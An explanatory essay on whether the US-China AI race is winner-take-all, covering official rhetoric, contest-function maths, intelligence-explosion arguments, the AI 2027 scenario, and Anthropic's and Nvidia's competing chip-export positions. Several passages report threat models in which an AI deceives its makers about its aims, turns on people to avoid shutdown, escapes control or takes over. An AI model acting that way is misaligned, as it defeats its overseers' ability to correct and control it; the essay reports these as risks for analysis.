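# Is the AI race between great powers winner-take-all, and what would winning mean?

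## What a winner-take-all AI race would be

The AI race is the rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Politicians, company executives and security analysts often call it winner-take-all, meaning that the side that is even slightly ahead will get all or nearly all of the gains. A government that believes this has reason to spend heavily and take large risks for a few months' advantage, while one that doesn't can treat AI like other important industries, in which the runner-up also does well.

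Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes computing power, called compute. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) counts chips, data centres and electricity as compute, and assumes that a company must divide it among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such tasks. Writers differ on how capable AI must be to count as AGI, so two governments could disagree about whether either had reached it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Froman, in *China, the United States, and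 the AI Race*, describes it as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power.

Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The largest prize anyone attaches to the race is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority great enough to allow "complete world domination".

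### How officials came to speak of winning

On 1 September 2017, in a "science lesson" to open the school year, Russian president Vladimir Putin told students that AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported his now-famous claim that "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credited Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

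In the mid-2020s, official U.S. documents began to describe AI as a race to be won. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *America's AI Action Plan*, the national strategy the Trump White House published in July 2025, says the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap economic and military benefits. David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the reason to win was to remain "the leading economic and military power" (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

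Trump has since simplified the message. In a July interview, he said he expected "whoever's number one" to win (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for more government oversight, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for slower development. Trump answered that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The shortest statement of the doctrine, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", comes from the same month and is quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

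These speakers described different contests. Putin named a prize, ruling the world, but didn't say what a winner would have to achieve to get it. The commission named an achievement, AGI. The White House named a measure of who is ahead, the size of the ecosystem, and several rewards. Trump's 2026 slogan contains neither an achievement nor a prize, so no event could show it to be wrong.

### Races and competitions

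Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race has a clearly defined goal state, which is why there is no "GDP race". Countries compare their gross domestic product and try to raise it, but no level of output ends the contest, so "competition" is the more accurate word. News coverage blurred this difference from the start. Putin had spoken of the "leader in this sphere", a position that a country can hold one year and lose the next. The Associated Press opened *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler ...'* (2017) by describing the future ruler as whoever reaches a "breakthrough", which is a defined goal.

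Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions: AGI is technically feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and some other power is already racing or is likely to. The second assumption gives the race a finish line, because a state either can dominate everyone else or cannot. Without a decisive advantage, progress in AI could still bring large benefits, including benefits relative to rivals, but the leader could not dominate the other nations, at least if they acted jointly, and they might eventually catch up.

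Officials like to compare the AI race to past races whose outcomes were less clear than the comparison suggests. The White House plan, for example, cites the space race as one that America won. The Soviet Union put the first person into space and the United States put the first people on the Moon, so the winner depends on which achievement counts as the finish. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* calls the result inconclusive and adds that both countries then retreated from human space exploration for decades.

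The atomic bomb was a clearer goal. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that being first mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States did. Roggeveen finds it less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. The value of a lead in the same weapon depended on whether the powers were already fighting for survival, and on what the leader could do before others caught up.

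### From a lead to a prize

Whether a contest has a finish line is a separate matter from how much a lead is worth in it. Piecework shows what the opposite of winner-take-all looks like: someone who picks 60 boxes of apples while a neighbour picks 40 earns 60% of the wages. Economists describe the whole range of cases with contest functions, formulas that turn the contestants' efforts into chances or shares. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, mention tournaments, conflict and sports among their uses, as well as rent-seeking, the pursuit of gains such as government favours that create no new wealth. The standard formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. If two sides make efforts *x* and *y*, the first side's share of the prize is

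share = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent *r* sets how sharply the outcome responds to a lead. Equal efforts give each side half, whatever the exponent. If the efforts are 60 and 40, the leader's effort is 1.5 times the rival's. With *r* = 1 the leader gets 60%, as in the orchard. With *r* = 3 the ratio becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which gives the leader 77%. If the lead were only 51 to 49, the exponent would have to be far higher to give the leader the same share.

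| r | Leader's share, efforts 60 and 40 | Leader's share, efforts 51 and 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 10 | 98% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 98% |

An exponent of 10 makes a contest nearly winner-take-all when one side is 50 percent larger than the other, but near equals would still divide the prize about 60 to 40. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) observes that as the exponent grows without limit, the larger side wins everything, however small its margin. Frederick Lanchester's 1916 equations of combat have this property. The value of *r* for AI has to come from evidence about how each prize works, because the formula doesn't supply it.

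Hirshleifer gives the formula two readings. The result may be a side's share of a divisible prize, such as 60% of the world's spending on AI, or its probability of winning a prize that only one side can have. For example, a side with a 60% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage faces a 40% chance that its rival gains it instead. In this second reading, one side takes everything even when the exponent *r* is 1. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), a paper on contest theory, uses "winner-take-all" in this sense when it describes Tullock's model as arguably the most popular model of such contests. But when the exponent is low, a small lead only slightly raises a side's chance of winning. The argument that a country must stay a few months ahead because the winner takes all therefore requires both an indivisible prize and a high exponent.

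How much the loser keeps also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this with a number, *W*, between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the danger of an accident, the winner receives 1 and the loser keeps 1 − *W*. If the front-runner has a 77% chance of winning and *W* is 1, its expected payoff is 0.77 and the laggard's is 0.23. If *W* is 0.2, the expected payoffs are about 0.95 and 0.85. The odds of winning are the same in both cases, but when *W* is 0.2 the laggard has little reason to take risks to catch up.

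Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. In Tullock's version, a side that makes no effort loses everything as soon as its opponent makes any. In the difference version it keeps something, which Hirshleifer thought truer to struggles between nations, because a victor finds it hard to locate and extract all the spoils. The versions also give different results when both sides grow. If both double their efforts, from 60 and 40 to 120 and 80, the ratio is unchanged and so is Tullock's result. But the difference doubles, and with one of Hirshleifer's illustrative settings the leader's share rises from 69% to 83%. So if a country holds a constant percentage lead in a fast-growing technology, its share stays the same in Tullock's version but increases in Hirshleifer's.

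In both formulas, whoever is ahead, however slightly, gets more than half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive strategic advantage may work differently. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, they write, advocates of racing seem to imagine one level at which AI overpowers anyone even one level behind. Overpowering a rival may instead take something like level 30 against the rival's level 15. In that case, a country could reach AGI first and stay ahead throughout without winning anything decisive, because its lead was never large enough.

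### Prizes, holders and measures

The prizes people attach to AI are roughly commercial, military, economic and rule-setting, and different parties would collect them. The commercial prize would go first to companies. In Gan's model, three AI developers compete for commercial leadership, and their chances depend on when each develops AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Chris Lehane, head of global affairs at OpenAI, which hopes to sell AI infrastructure to the world, said at an event in March 2025 that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", Axios reported. The American state would benefit indirectly, through taxes, jobs and any influence it has over the supply of AI to foreign customers.

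Military superiority would belong to a state, or to an alliance whose members share the technology. Faster economic growth would go to a whole country, but it does not fit the contest formula well, because one country can grow without reducing another's growth. Two countries can divide world output, but a country may grow richer while its share of that output falls. The power to set rules, such as technical standards for AI products, works through other countries' agreement or dependence. The White House plan describes victory for "the United States and its allies" but does not explain how they would share it.

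A company, its home government and that government's allies may also want different things from the same success. Rendall and colleagues mention that a non-state actor could use superintelligence to take over. They add that if superintelligence escaped human control, no country would win the race.

Measures of who is ahead vary as much as the prizes. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated Trump's January 2026 claim half true, because experts put the U.S. lead in models at a few months, while its lead in the quality and quantity of AI chips was commanding. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a 2025 government test in which the best American model beat China's DeepSeek V3.1 by 20% on software engineering. China is far ahead on another of Froman's measures, having installed about 295,000 industrial robots in its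 factories in 2024, against about 34,000 in the United States.

The same lead in months can be a small or a large gap in capability, depending on when it is measured. Gan's calculations include an illustrative scenario, built on one forecasting group's assumptions, in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists. Gan's equations imply that the leader covers about 4% of the capability scale in the first three months. Progress speeds up along the way, and the leader covers the second half of the scale in about the last three months. A rival three months behind would therefore be only about halfway up the scale when the leader reached the top.

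The question of whether the race between great powers is winner-take-all therefore needs a separate answer for each prize. Does a lead in models grow as AI takes over more of AI research, or shrink as rivals copy and catch up? Will the world's customers settle on one country's AI, or buy from several? Could a country get and keep a lead large enough to overcome an opponent's cyber defences, armed forces and nuclear deterrent? And if AI raises economic growth, will an early start compound until one country's output dwarfs every other country's, or will the others follow a few years behind?

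## The case that the first to superintelligence wins decisively

Military dominance is the prize most likely to go entirely to whoever is slightly ahead. The argument that it would starts with AI research. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits the statistician I. J. Good with first discussing an intelligence explosion, in 1965. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether the first of several competing projects to start such an explosion would end up without serious rivals.

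Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, give the name "dominance doctrine" to the view that it would. In its strongest version the argument has five premises:

1. AI will become able to do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. AI progress will then speed up greatly, because each improved system does the next round of research better.
3. A lead of a few months will therefore become a large gap in capability.
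4. The side with the more capable AI will turn that gap into new weapons, better strategy and far greater industrial output.
5. It will then be able to stop its rivals' AI programmes, or subdue the rivals themselves, before they catch up.

If all five premises hold, even an initial lead of a few months brings a decisive strategic advantage. But the argument needs every premise, so someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance. A one-in-three chance that some country will dominate the world is still alarming, so a government could act on the argument without finding it convincing.

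### How months become a large gap

Bostrom made the speed of progress depend on two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount and quality of the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists further improvement:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

While people do the research, optimisation power (the effort applied to improving AI) rises slowly. Once AI does most of the research, optimisation power rises with the AI's own capability. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving AI further) stays constant, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and capability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to capability, the two effects cancel and capability grows at a steady pace, so fully automating research doesn't guarantee an explosion.

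Faster exponential growth can widen the gap in capability between two countries without lengthening the leader's head start. Suppose one country is three months ahead and capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year. The leader is then about 19% more capable than its rival. If capability doubles every month instead, the same three months make the leader eight times as capable.

Bostrom divided takeoffs into those lasting minutes to days, months to years, and decades to centuries. A takeoff of days would probably leave one project alone at the front, because rivals are rarely only days behind. One lasting decades would give many others time to follow. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible for takeoffs of months or years, the range in which most of today's forecasts fall.

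According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine hold that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow. They quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic, raising money to train leading models, predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the premises into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024, then founded the AI Futures Project to write the story (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*). Its central quantity is a multiplier, the number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress a company makes in one month with its AI's help.

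| Milestone in the scenario | Date | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coders, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 4 |
| AI matches the best human AI researchers, faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | 25 |
| AI vastly outperforms the best human AI researchers | November 2027 | 250 |
| AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

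Research speeds up less than the size of the AI workforce might suggest. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding AI, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working 30 times faster. They only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become bottlenecks. Chips also accumulate at their usual rate, so when algorithmic progress is 10 times faster than normal in June, total progress is only about 5 times faster.

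In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's model, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in February 2027, but then falls behind again. By August, China's DeepCent is two months behind, and AI is speeding up its algorithmic progress 10-fold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain. Two months at those rates would give OpenBrain 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress and DeepCent 20, adding two and a half years' worth to the gap. *AI 2027* attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to a shortage of compute, because China has 10% of the world's supply and American companies together have 70%. A rival with the same model and more chips might therefore have overtaken OpenBrain.

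The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its AI, which has been deceiving everyone about its aims, kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, the United States pools its companies' compute and brings in outside researchers, and they build a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. By then China also has a superintelligence, but it is weaker and doesn't share its makers' goals. The Americans give it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation instead of destroying it. So even in the ending that goes well for the United States, its lead brings a favourable bargain rather than outright victory.

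When they published, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Their forecasts have since moved back and forth. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

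The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

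Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. In the most aggressive version of their model less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4%. When they kept only the model runs that fitted the new estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasts moved this far largely because of one estimate, so they could move a long way again.

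Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation from the same evidence gives superintelligence within a year, provided the acceleration compounds. In Bostrom's terms, compounding requires that recalcitrance not rise as fast as optimisation power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR has so far found no sign of strong diminishing returns.

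All this bears on whether and how quickly AI will automate research. Lifland and colleagues give a reason to doubt that automation would open a large gap between countries. If an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, they write, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the model itself.

### From capability to dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an investment firm focused on AGI, gives the fullest account of how a gap in AI capability would affect a war. *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was in prepared defences and at least as large as the American-led coalition's force. The coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000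 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years.

On this account, superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If each calendar year brought ten years of progress, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of progress, equal to the coalition's lead over Iraq. A three-month lead would amount to only two and a half years of weapons development, a gap that is not unusual between rival armed forces.

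Aschenbrenner nonetheless thinks that a lead of months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, because a few months could then separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The superhuman AI might win by itself before its owner had deployed it widely. It could shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms or design bioweapons. The Gulf War is a precedent for the broad advance in military technology behind the claim about years, but not for the claim about months, which depends on what the first superintelligent systems could do almost immediately.

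If AI solves robotics, Aschenbrenner expects the economy to grow by tens of percent a year and robot factories to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. On his view, the resulting military superiority would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum counter with the work of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who conclude from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. If military strength depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, a country with brilliant designs still has to build them. Robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, and production delays give rivals time to react.

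Superior weapons don't guarantee political control. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that AI "wonder-weapons" would dramatically change war, but argues that states would still face important constraints in turning military power into the political results they want. In the Gulf War, for example, the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

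Aschenbrenner's idea of winning is more limited than Bostrom's "complete world domination". In his account, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal once its victory was clear. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years rather than two months, partly so that it could use six months of it to make its AI safe and still be ahead.

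### Advocates and forecasters

Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States "must win". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission drew a similar conclusion in 2024 when it recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the race to AGI and survive the dangers of superintelligence.

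Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would harm America's prospects against China. Both companies sell frontier models and would gain from light regulation.

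Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of the same reasoning about speed and power but don't recommend a race. They wrote that *AI 2027* was "not a recommendation or exhortation", and the November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Some readers have missed this. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* complains that people broadly take the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, and points to an interview in which JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had read it.

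Predicting a race can also help start one, because each side has more reason to hurry if it thinks the other is hurrying. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that an account presented as a description of the world makes the dangers it describes more likely.

### A level or a gap

Premises three to five leave open how much superiority it takes to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum contrast a case where an AI can overpower anyone one level behind with a case where it needs to be at level 30 to overpower a rival at level 15. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI climbs one level a month. If level 20 is enough to defeat anyone below it, the leader has three months in which it could win after reaching that level. If victory takes a gap of 15 levels, the leader is only three levels ahead and would need a lead of 15 months.

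The atomic bomb looked like a threshold of the first sort. Only the United States had it from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and Bostrom discussed that monopoly as a chance to establish a single world authority, either by threatening the Soviet nuclear programme or by agreement. The United States proposed international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The monopoly brought the United States no lasting dominance, although its arsenal was small at first and the government never tried to use it for that purpose.

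Believers in an intelligence explosion can accept that winning takes a large gap in capability, because fast progress would turn a short lead into a large gap. If AI climbs five levels a month, a three-month lead becomes a 15-level gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that this could happen. They cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who argue that diminishing returns from adding compute and data make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. But AI that finds more efficient algorithms might escape those limits, since each improvement would help it find the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether those gains would shrink as well.

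The fast progress would also have to last, or the leader would have to act quickly. If the intelligence explosion stopped at some physical or practical limit, a rival three months behind could reach the same limit three months later and close the gap. Whether winning requires a certain level of capability or a large enough lead over rivals, a leader with a short lead has limited time to act, and its rivals have a strong reason to shorten that time.

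Rivals could use theft or force against the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a five-level cybersecurity scale whose top level is security against the best-resourced state attackers. Most observers place AI companies at levels 2 to 3. A country that feared domination might also sabotage or bomb data centres. *AI 2027* predicts that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, because rivals can see the advantage coming.

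An intelligence explosion might also fail to produce a national winner because people could lose control of the AI. If the explosion were fast enough to turn a three-month lead into a decisive gap, people would have only months to make sure that the AI obeys them. Amadori and colleagues identify the belief that operators will keep control as central to the dominance doctrine, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence outside human control might itself end up on top. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A faster explosion makes a decisive gap more likely, but it weakens the case that a government would benefit from it.

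### A decisive advantage without a sudden takeoff

The argument may not depend on a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in AI capability. In his 2016 essay *Decisive strategic advantage without a hard takeoff*, Kaj Sotala argued that an AI could become able to overpower humanity without one. An AI with its own aims would weigh the expected benefits of cooperating with people against those of turning on them, so it might act well before it had overwhelming superiority, for example because it expected people to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues cite the essay in describing a standoff in which humans and AI each have an incentive to strike first.

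Sotala was writing about an AI acting against humans, but similar reasoning applies to states. If one country's AI-driven industry grew by 20% a year and its rival's grew by 5%, the ratio between them would nearly quadruple in ten years without any sudden jump. The faster-growing country might also attack or coerce its rival without complete superiority if it thought waiting was more dangerous.

This version of the argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require rivals to fail to respond for years. In that time they could copy the leader's technology, form alliances or expand their arsenals. An AI that gained influence inside a country would face less of this resistance, because the people best placed to stop it would be relying on its work. Gaining a decisive advantage slowly is therefore more plausible for an AI seeking power than for a state seeking to dominate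 a well-armed rival.

### Evidence against the premises

All five premises are empirical, though some are much easier to test than others.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI does most or all AI research | Companies still need leading human researchers to choose problems and interpret results, long after AI has taken over the coding |
| Progress speeds up greatly | AI does most of the research, but progress stays steady because experiments wait for compute or useful ideas become harder to find |
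| A lead of months becomes a large gap | Followers' delay shrinks as fast as progress accelerates, for example from six months to three when the pace doubles |
| The gap yields weapons, strategy and industry | Much better AI produces designs quickly, but testing and manufacture still take years |
| The leader can stop or subdue rivals | Rivals with weaker AI can still retaliate, steal the leader's models or rebuild what they lose |

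Companies and outside evaluators can check the first two premises as the work proceeds, and anyone who tests each country's best models can track the third. Weapons development will be harder to observe because governments keep it secret. It may be impossible to test the last premise directly unless the leading country tries to subdue a rival, so governments would have to judge it beforehand from engineering, war games and history. They would also have to judge whether people would control the winning AI, which none of the five premises establishes.

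## The case for a lasting lead without a finish line

A lead in AI could be worth a great deal to a country even if it never let that country subdue its rivals. Many people in American companies and government take this view. They expect the United States and China to compete in AI indefinitely, and they think whoever is ahead gains wealth, security and influence for as long as the lead lasts. But they disagree about how to stay ahead, especially about whether to sell China the advanced chips used to train and run AI. Anthropic wants to withhold the chips so that Chinese models fall further behind. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, wants to sell them so that developers everywhere keep building on American technology.

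### Anthropic's case for restricting China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, objects that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". Anthropic instead describes an ongoing contest over who shapes the values and rules of a world with powerful AI. It divides the contest into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
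- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in their own companies and public services.
- Global distribution: which countries supply the AI stack (the chips, data centres, models and applications that deliver AI to users) on which the world economy runs.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable while AI changes their economies.

Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front because it expects better models to affect the balance of power the most and to attract customers. But it thinks China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

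Much of the harm Anthropic fears could happen without China defeating anyone. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI could do the work instead. It also expects armed forces to put new AI abilities to use within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

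The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects "transformative" AI.

| | The United States tightens controls | The United States leaves controls as they are or loosens them |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between American and Chinese models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| World market | Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese data centres and models spread, especially in poorer countries |
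| Cybersecurity | Democracies use AI to secure their networks | Chinese hackers gain more access to infrastructure in most countries |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments help shape them |

In the first scenario, China has nothing comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. This is the 12–24 month lead that Anthropic wants. In May 2026, it estimated the actual lead at "at least several months". American policy decides the outcome in both scenarios. They illustrate Anthropic's argument but don't test it, because Anthropic doesn't consider a future in which the United States tightens its controls and China keeps up anyway, or one in which the United States sells the chips and stays far ahead.

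Anthropic's plan relies on export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, because it thinks a lead in compute tends to grow. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find more efficient algorithms, which let each chip do more. For example, a country with ten times its rival's chips and algorithms twice as efficient effectively has twenty times as much compute. As AI takes over more of the research, a company with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

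Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having far less compute. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, chips rented in foreign data centres, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). If Anthropic is right, the gap should widen once the United States closes those routes. But algorithms are easier to copy than chip factories, so an algorithmic lead can compound only while the leader keeps its discoveries secret. If Chinese researchers keep learning or rediscovering the same methods, the American advantage may never extend much beyond chips.

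If a lead in compute compounded as Anthropic expects, the contest would be close to winner-take-all. Whoever was ahead when the compounding began would tend to pull further ahead, without ever reaching a finish line. Anthropic says there is a limited window to "lock in" the lead. In its first scenario, the lead attracts allies, customers and scientists, who then help extend it. Anthropic therefore rejects the idea of a final victory but keeps much of the urgency that usually goes with it.

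Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers, some of which offer open-weight models that anyone can download, run and modify. Tighter controls would hold those competitors back, and a ban on distillation would protect Anthropic's own products. But Anthropic also loses some customers because of its position. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said that since September 2025 the company had refused to serve companies with majority owners based in China, wherever those companies operate.

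### Winning as market share

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, gave a measurable definition of winning at an Amazon Web Services conference on 10 June 2025. MeriTalk reported him saying that if, in five years, American technology was "say, 80 percent of global compute, that's winning in my view". Sriram Krishnan, who worked under Sacks at the White House, told an audience that September that "the metric is market share". According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

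Measuring share by compute and by tokens can give different results. When a Chinese model runs on Nvidia chips, the chips count towards America's share of compute, but the tokens could count towards China's share of model use. America's share of compute may also rise while its advantage over China shrinks. Suppose data centres outside China hold 80 units of compute, all on American chips, and China has 20 units on its own chips. American chips then provide 80% of the total. If China buys 20 units of American chips, the American share rises to 83%, even though China's compute has doubled. In the same speech, Sacks said he also wanted a large gap in compute between the two countries and didn't want advanced chips going to America's adversaries, so his test wasn't originally an argument for selling such chips to China.

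Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes that argument. Malay Mail (2025) quoted him as saying in October, "We want the world to be built on American tech stack." He added that the United States had to be in China "to win their developers", and that a policy that lost it half of the world's AI developers would hurt it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said the United States was best served when the world's AI infrastructure was built on American technology. He also wants the United States to get the best chips first and to have access to more of them than any other country.

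The first argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that programmers come to depend on the chips they use. They write AI software to suit particular chips, and rewriting it for another maker's chips takes time and money. The software Chinese programmers write also helps make the chips they use, whether Nvidia's or Huawei's, more useful to everyone else. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "extremely foolish" to create a world in which open-source AI ran only on foreign technology and closed AI ran on American technology. In that world, a company in a third country that wanted a free Chinese model would have a reason to buy Chinese chips as well.

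Sacks also wants American technology to become "the standard". Once a country has data centres, software and trained staff that suit one supplier's products, later buyers there have reason to choose the same supplier. The supplier's home government also gains some influence, because it can threaten to cut off updates and replacements. But making that threat gives buyers who take it seriously a reason to develop their own chips, so the government may lose that influence.

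The last part of the argument is that revenue from sales to China can pay for research into Nvidia's next chips. Krishnan argued that these sales also take revenue away from Huawei and so slow its progress. Axios noted that the administration applied this idea inconsistently, because it was making American chipmakers hand over a share of their revenue from China, which left them with less to spend on research.

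The focus on market share rests on a belief that no one can keep a lead in models for long. If that is true, supplying the world's chips may be a more lasting prize. In August 2025 Sacks wrote that the top models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept leapfrogging each other, with no superintelligence pulling far ahead, as Fortune (2025) reported. By July 2026, however, he was treating model rankings as a sign of who was winning. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard, he called it "concerning" and proposed lighter regulation of American companies in response, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

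Nvidia has a clear financial interest in the argument. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company had written down billions of dollars earlier that year after the administration restricted its sales to China. Sacks is a technology investor whose firm, Craft Ventures, moved to divest its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House.

### The dispute over chips for China

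Amodei argues that selling chips to China is self-defeating even if the aim is market share, because the chips, including older ones, help Chinese companies improve models that compete with American ones. In Anthropic's second scenario, China runs its domestic AI partly on American chips, which frees Chinese-made chips for data centres in other countries. Nvidia's sales would then raise the American share of compute at first but help a rival chipmaker take customers elsewhere.

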